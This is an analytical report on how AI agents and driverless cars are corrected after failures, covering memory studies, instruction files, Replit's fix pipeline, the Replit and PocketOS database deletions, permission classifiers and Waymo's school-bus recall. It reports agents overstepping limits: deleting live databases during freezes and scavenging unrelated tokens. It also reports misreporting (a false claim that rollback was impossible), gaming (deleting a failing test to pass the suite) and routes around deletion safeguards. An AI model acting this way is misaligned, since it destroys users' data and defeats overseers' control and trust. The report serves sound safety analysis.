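The strongest evidence for stored lessons comes from agents that write notes about their own work. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), agents worked through 684 tasks on test websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. After each task, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded, without seeing a correct answer. The system then wrote several notes, drawing strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures. Each note had a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. Before the next task, the system added notes from the most similar past tasks to the system prompt.

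The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed. The middle column gives the results for an older method that stores only routines from successful tasks.

| Model | No memory | Successful routines | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank helped all three models and reduced the number of steps they needed per task. These models are now old, and a stronger one may have less to gain from notes about how to use a website. Most failures also remained. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the failure rate fell from 59.5% to 51.2%. Ouyang and colleagues measured overall success, not how often an agent repeated a particular mistake after writing a note about it. The tasks also came from the same few websites, so a lesson from one task had a good chance of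 applying to the next.

When a model judges the agent's work, strategies from failed tasks can also be stored in memory as successful ones. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time, for successes and failures alike. If the agent completes 40.5% of its tasks, the judge will correctly label about 32% of all tasks as successes and wrongly label another 12% as successes. About 27% of the strategies stored as successful would therefore come from failures.

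The share of strategies labelled successful that actually come from failed attempts rises as tasks get harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash without memory completed only three of the 29 tasks that involved more than one website. At that success rate, the share would be about 68% with the same judge. The software would then retrieve those strategies for similar tasks, where the agent is most likely to repeat the error. For example, if a coding agent deletes a failing test to make the test suite pass and the judge marks the attempt as a success, the software will save deleting tests as a strategy for later tasks.

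The older method, which stores only successful routines, completed one of the 29 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while ReasoningBank completed four. Bad routines could explain the older method's result, but with so few tasks, so could chance.

ReasoningBank also just adds new notes to the old ones. Ouyang and colleagues kept this part simple to isolate the value of the notes themselves, and say that better methods of combining notes could improve the results. A product that runs for years would need a way to remove notes like the one about pence.

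### When tidying up destroys the lessons

Having a model rewrite its notes from time to time can reduce clutter, but it can also leave an agent less accurate than it would be with no notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after each task on AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates email, file storage and other everyday apps. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 63.7% without notes. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%.

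Zhang and colleagues use the term "context collapse" for when a model rewrites its stored lessons and loses most of them. In their example, one rewrite removed more than 99% of the text, although nobody had decided that any of the lessons were wrong. They give only this example, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

They also describe a slower loss, in which repeated rewriting makes instructions shorter and more generic. In earlier work on generating software tests, several rounds of rewriting kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". The rewritten instructions also often kept the faults of earlier versions.

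Their own system, ACE, updates its notes in small pieces instead of rewriting them all at once. One component attempts a task, a second works out what helped and what went wrong, and a third turns the findings into short, separate entries. Ordinary software then merges these into the existing notes. Each entry has counters for how often it has helped and how often it has done harm, and a later step removes duplicates. The counters could reveal an outdated note, but only after it had caused some failures and only if the agent correctly attributed those failures to it.

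ACE beat other methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. On AppWorld, it raised accuracy by up to 17.1 points using only the results of running the agent's code, with no correct answers to learn from. Code provides unusually good feedback because most broken commands produce an error message. An agent that gives medical advice gets no error message when it quotes the wrong normal range for a liver test.

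Zhang and colleagues argue that models work better with long, detailed notes than with summaries, and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) suggests that the best length depends on the task. In its system, an agent improves its own method of writing notes, and the resulting text ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. The paper reports better results than ACE's with fewer tokens.

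The same paper tested weaker models with notes written for strong ones. Its notes lost 4–7% less performance in the move than notes from earlier methods. They still lost some, so a written lesson can be moved to another model but becomes less useful.

### Do instruction files help coding agents?

People write most of the lessons in instruction files, or ask an agent to draft them. Gloaguen and colleagues tested both kinds of file with four combinations of agent and model. The agents included Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They used 300 established programming tasks from popular projects, plus 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known projects whose programmers had written instruction files. In each task, the agent tried to fix a bug or add a feature, and tests checked the result.

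Agent-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the established tasks and 2 points on the new ones. Files from the projects' own programmers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. But the agent-written files raised costs by 20% on the established tasks and 23% on the new ones, because the agents ran more tests, read more files and searched more widely.

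The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used the tool 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. But the project overviews that many files contain did not help agents find the relevant code any sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with newer models. Claude Code and Codex attempted real tasks from three projects under three conditions: with no instruction file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with reference pages the agent could look up as needed. In that order, Claude Code passed 24, 25 and 25 of 45 runs per condition, and Codex passed 30, 29 and 27 of 51. The study would have missed all but a very large effect, since Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 points.

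Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more informative. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead. In another, the agent built the whole feature but introduced a bug. No fact about the project would have prevented either mistake. The agents lacked skill or judgement, which is hard to supply in a file.

Khatri cites a study by Lulla and colleagues that found a different benefit, in which instruction files reduced agents' running time and the amount of text they produced. Khatri suggests that studies disagree partly because each used a different family of agents, and a task that is borderline for one may be trivial or impossible for another. That can't be the full explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex and Qwen Code as well as Claude Code.

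All of these studies measure whether a file makes agents better programmers in general. A team that writes a note after a failure wants to know whether that particular failure becomes rarer. The figures on uv are more relevant to this question than the success rates, and so is one of Khatri's side results. The instruction file of a project called opshin included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per session without the file, 2.44 times with the warning in its prompt, and 1.67 times when it could look up the same text. Sessions also became about a quarter shorter.

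Khatri noticed this pattern only after the experiment. It rests on a handful of tasks and could be chance, and Codex sessions did not get shorter. If the effect is real, it shows that a written warning can reduce a behaviour without eliminating it. With the warning, Claude Code did the slow thing less often, but still more than twice per session.

A team can test its own notes far more directly. It can give the agent several tasks that involve prices, run each one 20 times with the note about pence and 20 times without it, and count the wrong prices. If the agent gets the prices right either way, perhaps because a newer model checks the database first, the team can delete the note.

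### How Replit turns production failures into changes

Replit has built a more elaborate system for learning from failures, and it keeps most of the lessons in software instead of notes. The fullest description is *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's own account by ZenML, which sells AI infrastructure. The summary describes changes to the agent's prompts, tools and surrounding software, as well as switches between models, but no retraining of a model's weights.

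The process runs roughly as follows:

1. A system called Telescope reconstructs each session from the user's messages, the agent's replies, the tool calls and the errors. It summarises what went wrong and groups similar summaries together.
2. Engineers decide which groups are worth investigating.
3. An agent reads the affected sessions, proposes a cause and writes a possible fix, along with its reasoning.
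4. The system tests the fix on ViBench, Replit's benchmark for building apps, and compares the results with recent ones. Replit also runs A/B tests on most changes to the agent.
5. The agent recommends releasing the fix, working on it further or dropping it. Engineers make the decision.
6. The system records what it tried and what happened, including the attempts that failed, and later runs use this record.

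The last step adds a memory feature to the improvement process, which should stop the agent from proposing the same failed fix every month. Like other memory features, it can become outdated, because an idea that failed with one model may work with the next.

In the one case ZenML describes, Telescope found a small but growing group of sessions in which the agent's working environment wasn't set up properly. The problem didn't stand out in Replit's overall figures. The agent read the sessions, wrote a patch, added a test for the fault and ran ViBench to check that ordinary use still worked. Engineers approved the change and released it the same day.

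Replit looked for a pattern across sessions instead of reacting to one complaint, and it kept a test that can catch the same fault in later versions. Other developers often skip these steps. ZenML reports that users' sentiment recovered afterwards, but sentiment is an indirect measure, and ZenML doesn't report how many sessions had the fault before and after the patch. Telescope could supply that number, since Replit also uses it to see whether a fix is shrinking the group of failures it targeted. Even then, someone would need to check the neighbouring groups, because a partial fix can change how a failure looks and move it to another group.

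Georgian, an investment firm, created the ViBench benchmark with Replit. Its *Vibe Check* describes ViBench as a test that Replit's releases must pass, and Replit runs it about ten times a week. In the benchmark's original form, one agent builds an app from scratch from a plain-English description, and a second agent then uses the app in a browser to see whether it works. ZenML warns that the two agents may have the same blind spots. If the tests reward the wrong thing, the process will also steer Replit's agent towards it.

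The current version also shows that a model can pass almost all tests and still often fail to deliver a fully working product. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes 17 web products that an agent has to build through 241 successive requests, with 544 test plans to check the results. The three best models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of attempts. Each product has 32 test plans on average, so if a model passed 98% of them and its failures were spread at random, only about 52% of its products (0.98³²) would pass every test plan.

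Catasta, Replit's president and head of AI, also found that over three releases, one family of models went from producing working products on 3% of the benchmark's public tasks to 53%. Replit chooses its models with this benchmark, so a large part of any improvement its customers notice may come from the companies that train the models. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Catasta, credits Replit's process with "compounding overnight gains". To separate those gains from the effect of better models, Replit would have to compare an old version of its software with the current one, using the same model in both.

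### Does memory amount to learning?

Storing lessons outside the model can clearly count as learning by Bosch and Olsson's definition, in which learning means the improvements a company makes with its feedback. Stored lessons made agents more successful in the experiments on ReasoningBank and ACE, and they take effect much faster than retraining. Anyone can read them. A new colleague who sees the note about pence can spot that it is out of date, whereas OpenAI needed months and several investigations to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. A wrong note can be deleted in a moment without changing anything else about the model.

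A note in one person's memory doesn't help the next person with the same problem, and the company may never hear about it. Instruction files can also grow too long. A project that adds one 30-word lesson a week will have more than 3,000 words after two years, almost five times the average length of the files that Gloaguen and colleagues studied. Each new lesson makes the others a little easier to overlook. Personal memory can do harm even when every note is accurate, and OpenAI has said that memory sometimes made ChatGPT's flattery worse.

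The most serious weakness of a note is that it works only if the software retrieves it and the model follows it. Coding agents have deleted databases despite written instructions that should have prevented it. On the scale hospitals use to rank remedies, a note belongs with warning labels, among the weaker remedies, however well it is worded.

Notes work well for facts and conventions that a model could not guess, such as which tool a project uses or what unit its prices are in, as long as an occasional lapse is tolerable. They are much less suitable for teaching skills, as Khatri's near misses suggest, or for preventing actions that must never happen.

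They are also a useful stopgap. The programmer can write the note about pence today, so that tomorrow's pages show the right prices. Later the team can add an automatic check that rejects any page whose prices don't match the database, or change the code so that it can't confuse pence with pounds. After that, nobody needs the note, and someone should delete it before it goes out of date.

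## Coding agents that deleted databases: warnings compared with permissions

In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live production database despite instructions that should have prevented it. The companies involved gave unusually detailed accounts of the incidents, which make it possible to compare warnings with stronger fixes.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He wrote on SaaStr that he repeatedly told the agent to stop making changes, including in eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) calls this "code and action freeze" a protective measure, but it existed only as text in the conversation, and Lemkin found that Replit had no way to enforce it.

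The app used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, and the agent could write to it. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reversed database changes.

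Lemkin says the agent lied and tried to conceal what it had done. A simpler possible explanation for the false claim about rollback is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation and produced a plausible answer. Lemkin lists that lack of access among the causes.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April. An agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

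1. The agent found that a login credential didn't match.
2. It searched for another one and found a token, a string of characters that works like a password, in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web domains at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It used the token to send Railway's API, the interface that programs use, a request to delete a volume, which is a virtual disk.
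4. Railway deleted the volume at once. It held the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds. When customers arrived on Saturday to collect cars, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane published his account before Railway recovered the data on Sunday. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane. By then, the firms had gone about two days without their recent records.

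Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane says the deletion destroyed them too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The recovery succeeded, so a usable copy survived somewhere.

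Crane also says every Railway token had unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. As he describes them, most of the narrower tokens limit which projects or environments a program can reach, not what it can do there. A token for managing live domains might still have been able to delete the live volume.

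### What a confession is worth

Both agents admitted fault in writing. Replit's agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had destroyed months of work, although Lemkin had been building the app for only nine days. The agent in Cursor listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

A model writes this kind of confession by continuing a conversation that already contains the rules, the deletion and an angry question. Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin's question, in which he had already said that the agent deleted the database without permission during a freeze. A new session would start without the confession, and saving the confession as a memory note would only add another instruction.

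Even a correct explanation is weak evidence, because the agent may have known the rules when it broke them. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that analyses of its internals indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

Cursor or Anthropic could learn more by recreating the situation. They could give the agent a copy of the project with a mismatched credential and a harmless decoy token, run the test 100 times, and count how often the agent uses the token. Even if the agent never used it, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

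### The fixes that followed

Replit supplied both the agent and the hosting, so it could change both. Railway announced changes after the PocketOS deletion, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement by the time the data was recovered. In his post, Crane mostly demands changes from suppliers and announces none to how PocketOS handles tokens.

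| Type of fix | After the Replit deletion | After the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Replit gave its agent access to its documentation | None announced |
| Confirmation steps | None announced at the time | Crane called for approvals that an agent cannot complete |
| Restricted credentials | Replit kept the agent out of production by default and promised a planning-only mode | Railway promised to make the scope of each token clearer |
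| Separate test and live databases | Replit introduced them automatically | PocketOS already had a staging environment |
| Delayed deletion | None announced at the time | Railway made API deletions reversible for 48 hours |
| Backups | Replit improved rollback and added one-click restore | Railway also delayed the deletion of backups |

*Instructions* had already failed in both cases. Access to the documentation might have led Replit's agent to suggest a rollback, but would not have stopped the deletion. Instructions can also fail to cover a harmful action. Crane's setup had a rule against guessing, which did apply, but its rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, did not cover deleting a Railway volume.

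*A confirmation step* would have paused the request until someone approved it. The approval has to come through a channel the agent can't use, such as a text message, because an agent that can send a deletion request can usually also type the volume's name to confirm it.

A token restricted to domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion whatever the agent concluded about the task, because Railway's server would have rejected the request. Tessl reports that Replit has since added a planning-only mode, which is also a restriction because the agent can read and discuss the code but not change it. The mode protects a project only while the user stays in it, so Lemkin doubted that it was a true code freeze.

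Keeping test and live databases separate protects live data only if their credentials are separate too. Separate databases would have kept the Replit agent's commands on test data, but they did not protect PocketOS, where one token worked for both.

*Delayed deletion* would have let the mistake happen but made it quick to reverse. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) explains that the dashboard already had a 48-hour delay when the API did not. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so the same delay in the API would have left enough time to undo it. A company that lost a volume at 6 pm on a Friday and noticed at 9 am on Monday would be 15 hours too late. The delay also covers only whole volumes. If an agent logs in to the database and empties its tables, the volume remains, so there is no volume deletion to undo.

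*Backups* that the agent's credentials couldn't reach would have limited the loss even if every other protection failed. With a daily copy stored at another company, PocketOS could have lost at most a day of bookings and would not have needed to wait for Railway.

A credential that doesn't permit deletion would count as a strong remedy on the hospitals' scale. Confirmation steps look stronger than instructions because they involve a person, but they work only if that person is paying attention.

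### How carefully people read confirmations

Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

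Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow each action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It blocked 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

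The testers knew they were in a study and had no data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, which is consistent with inattention, while they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but people seem to review occasional large decisions more carefully than frequent small ones.

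The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tested it on 52 occasions when an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that even in the larger experiment 11% of the dangerous commands got through.

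### Why the first deletion did not prevent the second

Replit's fix applied only to Replit's customers. Cursor's agent works with whatever credentials it finds on the user's computer, and Railway is a separate company with its own rules about deletion. Replit's main fix would not have helped PocketOS, which already had a staging environment. The broader lesson that an agent should not be able to use a credential that can destroy live data did apply to PocketOS.

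Railway had not applied its own lesson everywhere either. People who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but the agent used an older API route that lacked this protection.

Anthropic knew about this behaviour before the PocketOS deletion. Its internal log of agent misbehaviour includes a case where an agent got a login error and began searching files for other tokens, which is almost exactly how the PocketOS incident began. In its safety document for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer, but judged that this did not affect the decision to release it. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes an Anthropic report that also mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use.

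Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode to block searches like this, but Crane was using an Anthropic model through Cursor, where auto mode didn't apply. If Anthropic had trained the model not to make such searches, Cursor's users would have been protected too, though less reliably than by a block.

### Later incidents and the record of the stronger fixes

Similar losses continued after April 2026, mostly through other routes. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a user of Cursor's forum says that on 13 May an agent on a live Windows server responded to the one-word request "sync" with a badly formed command that deleted files recursively. Cursor has a protection against deleting files, but it covers only the editor's built-in tools, according to a reply in another forum thread, *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*. Shell commands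 bypass it, much as the API bypassed Railway's dashboard.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. The error is similar to the one at PocketOS, but a newer model made it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another agent with access to a production server.

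These are individual reports, some unconfirmed, so they can't show whether such losses are becoming more common per session. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security software, and a count of cases doesn't show how often such damage happens.

Replit's separation of databases has the best record of any of the fixes, although the evidence is mostly about its design. By November 2026, Replit's documentation stated that the agent cannot modify the Replit-managed production database. For most apps, the agent can read live data, but only through a read-only copy. None of the later incidents above involved such a database. But Replit has not published figures on attempted or successful deletions.

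The change also took a long time to reach everyone. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says the separation applied to new apps. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original, the copy and their published versions all used the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin's loss.

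The agent can still reach live data in two ways. First, a user can connect an app to an outside database, which Replit's block doesn't cover, and the agent can check the app's stored credentials. Second, publishing the app applies changes in the test database's structure, such as a removed column, to the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets the user try them on a copy first, but the last safeguard is the user's approval.

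Outsiders can easily check Railway's fix, since any customer can delete an unimportant volume through the API and try to restore it. Abdelwahab's claim that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is true of instant deletion, but not of the tokens with excessive permissions that made it possible. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply confirmed the two-day grace period, while a customer was still asking for tokens with narrower permissions.

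### What restrictions cost

People use agents so that they don't have to supervise every step, and each restriction reduces that benefit. Replit's agent can no longer correct a wrong price in a live database, so the owner has to turn on editing and do it by hand. A sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, needs new settings for each new ability. Anthropic says anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

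If a restriction is too annoying, people remove it. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Users who disable confirmation steps have less protection than the product's documentation suggests.

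Auto mode interrupts people less. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions would face about two mistaken blocks, and the agent can usually find another way to continue. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the teams that adopted it may already have been more productive.

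Delayed deletion is even less of a burden, because the agent can keep working and the hosting company only has to store the data for two more days. A narrow token takes a few minutes to set up and causes trouble only when the agent needs access the token doesn't grant. The agent then has to stop and ask, which is what Crane wanted it to do when the credential didn't match.

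## Waymo and school buses: failures that continued after a recall

The school district in Austin, Texas, has had cameras on all its buses since 2016, so it could keep counting illegal passes by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Without such cameras, the only recording of a driverless car illegally passing a school bus may belong to the company that runs the car.

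US school buses have stop arms, which are stop signs that fold out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop when the arm is out and the lights are flashing, and to wait until the bus moves again. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove past while the stop arms were still out. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes a video in which a car waited for a student to cross in front of it, then drove on while the student was still in the road.

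### The fault in the software

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side while children were getting off. A video of the incident led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, to open an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had probably happened already.

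Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August, deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

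Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating an increase in how often its cars passed buses with their stop arms out. The increase suggests that cars were already passing some stopped buses before the August release, so correcting that release might only bring the rate back to its earlier level.

The tickets also suggest more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. At least eight therefore had another cause, or one Waymo had not yet established. In some of the videos NewsNation describes, a car drove past the bus's first stop arm and halted abruptly beside the bus before passing the second. That looks more like recognising the bus too late than trying to get out of its way. Waymo said the bus's lights and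 stop sign had not been visible in the Atlanta incident.

### What a software recall is

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect, along with a plan to fix it. The vehicles don't have to come off the road, and in a software recall the fix is an update.

Waymo decided on 30 October to release the update outside its normal schedule, and installed it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the update, and Waymo had no customers to notify because it owned every vehicle.

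Waymo completed the update on 17 November, three weeks before the recall, so the recall filing changed nothing in the cars. The filing put Waymo's account of the cause, the dates and the remedy on the public record, where NHTSA and others could compare it with later events. Any test of the fix should start from 17 November rather than from the recall.

### Violations after the update

| Date | Event | Violations Austin had counted that school year |
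|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | The district asks Waymo to fix the problem | 12 |
| 5 November | Waymo tells the district it has made software updates | |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the update | 19 |
| 1 December | Waymo has received another citation | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall | |
| Mid-January 2026 | The district publishes a new total | 24 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into the recall | |

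Five of the first 19 violations happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, called this proof that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". It was too early to tell, because Waymo was still installing the update on 14 November, when the latest of the five happened, and some or all of those cars may have had the old software. But Waymo's letter had given the district reason to think the problem was already solved.

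The later violations are better evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports 24 violations in total by mid-January. In one case, on 19 December, a car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the bus (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further violation on 25 March.

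Waymo also worked with the district on tests using real school buses. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that the tests were meant to help understand the patterns of the stop-arm lights and the conditions around them. If Waymo needed this data, its software may have had trouble recognising the signals, which is a different problem from the one in the recall report.

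On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate, and it can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's statement in the filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The filing lists eight citations from the Austin district, but Waymo's own count and the total are confidential.

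The query covers only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, which runs on nearly three-quarters of the company's vehicles (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). It won't show whether the fix also works in the sixth generation. The two generations can share a fault, as a recall over cars driving into standing water, which NHTSA (2026) acknowledged in May, covered both.

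### A wrong answer from a remote worker

At least one of the later violations involved a person. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules, reconstructed what happened on 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

1. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on the other side of an undivided road. It was the first vehicle to do so.
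2. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
3. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
5. A remote worker in Michigan answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so School Bus Fleet's headline goes too far in saying the agency determined that human error led to the violation. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't explain why the worker answered "No". The software also contributed, since it needed the worker's answer about a bus that was displaying flashing lights and two stop arms.

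### Why one update could not remove both causes

A Waymo car has to recognise that a school bus has its signals on, stop, and stay stopped until the signals go off. The fault from August affected the last step. The car stopped or began to stop, then drove on because the software prioritised clearing the road.

The November update corrected that priority, but the new rule applies only if the software treats the bus's signals as active. On 12 January the worker told the software that the signals were off, so the rule could have been working correctly when the car drove past. Better remote staff also could not have prevented violations in which the software moved the car without remote input.

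Telling remote staff to be more careful would be a weak remedy by hospital standards. Waymo could instead make the car stay stopped whenever its sensors detect a stop arm, whatever a remote worker says. This wouldn't cover cases where the sensors miss the arm or the software is unsure about it. In those cases, the car could wait until the bus leaves, but it might then block traffic behind a parked bus with faulty lights.

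It is unclear how many of the later violations involved remote staff. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and supply video of any remote help during an incident. The recall query is also meant to establish what caused the incidents after the update. If most of them began with a wrong answer from a remote worker, the update may have completely fixed the August fault and still left children at risk.

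### Keeping the cars off the road at school times

As a stronger remedy, the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This would have prevented nearly all encounters with the district's buses, reducing the danger from both the software and remote staff.

Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its recent software fixes were sufficient. A reasonable argument for refusing is that during a pause some passengers would have taken human-driven cars, and human drivers also pass school buses. But the district was asking for a pause only while Waymo showed that its fix worked, and Waymo had already told the district once that the problem was solved.

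Waymo did accept such a restriction after a different failure. In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo driving systems that could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. It then issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, that rules out freeway driving until Waymo has a better remedy. The restriction should work while it lasts, but it does not fix the underlying fault.

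### Did the violations become rarer?

A count of violations depends partly on how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus. Statisticians call the number of opportunities for a failure the exposure, and the rate that matters here is

violations ÷ encounters with a stopped school bus.

NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each vehicle had had. The most specific public figure seems to be from Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by Blad, who said its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. That is too vague to calculate a rate for Austin, and dividing Austin's violations by the national number would greatly understate it.

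Violations per week of school give a rough measure of change. In its November letter, the district calculated an average of 1.5 violations a week. Its count then rose by five in the eight weeks or so to mid-January, but schools were probably closed for about three of those weeks. Over the remaining five and a half, the rate was about 0.9 a week, a fall of 40%. Including the closed weeks, it was about 0.6 a week, a fall of 60%. At the old rate, the district would have expected about eight violations in the five and a half weeks of school. It would still have seen five or fewer about 17% of the time by chance, so the count to mid-January could not show whether the update had helped.

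The update's apparent success also depends on the starting point for comparison. Five violations happened between 5 and 14 November, while Waymo was installing the update, so a comparison with those days would make it look much more successful. That cluster was unusual, and some decline was likely anyway.

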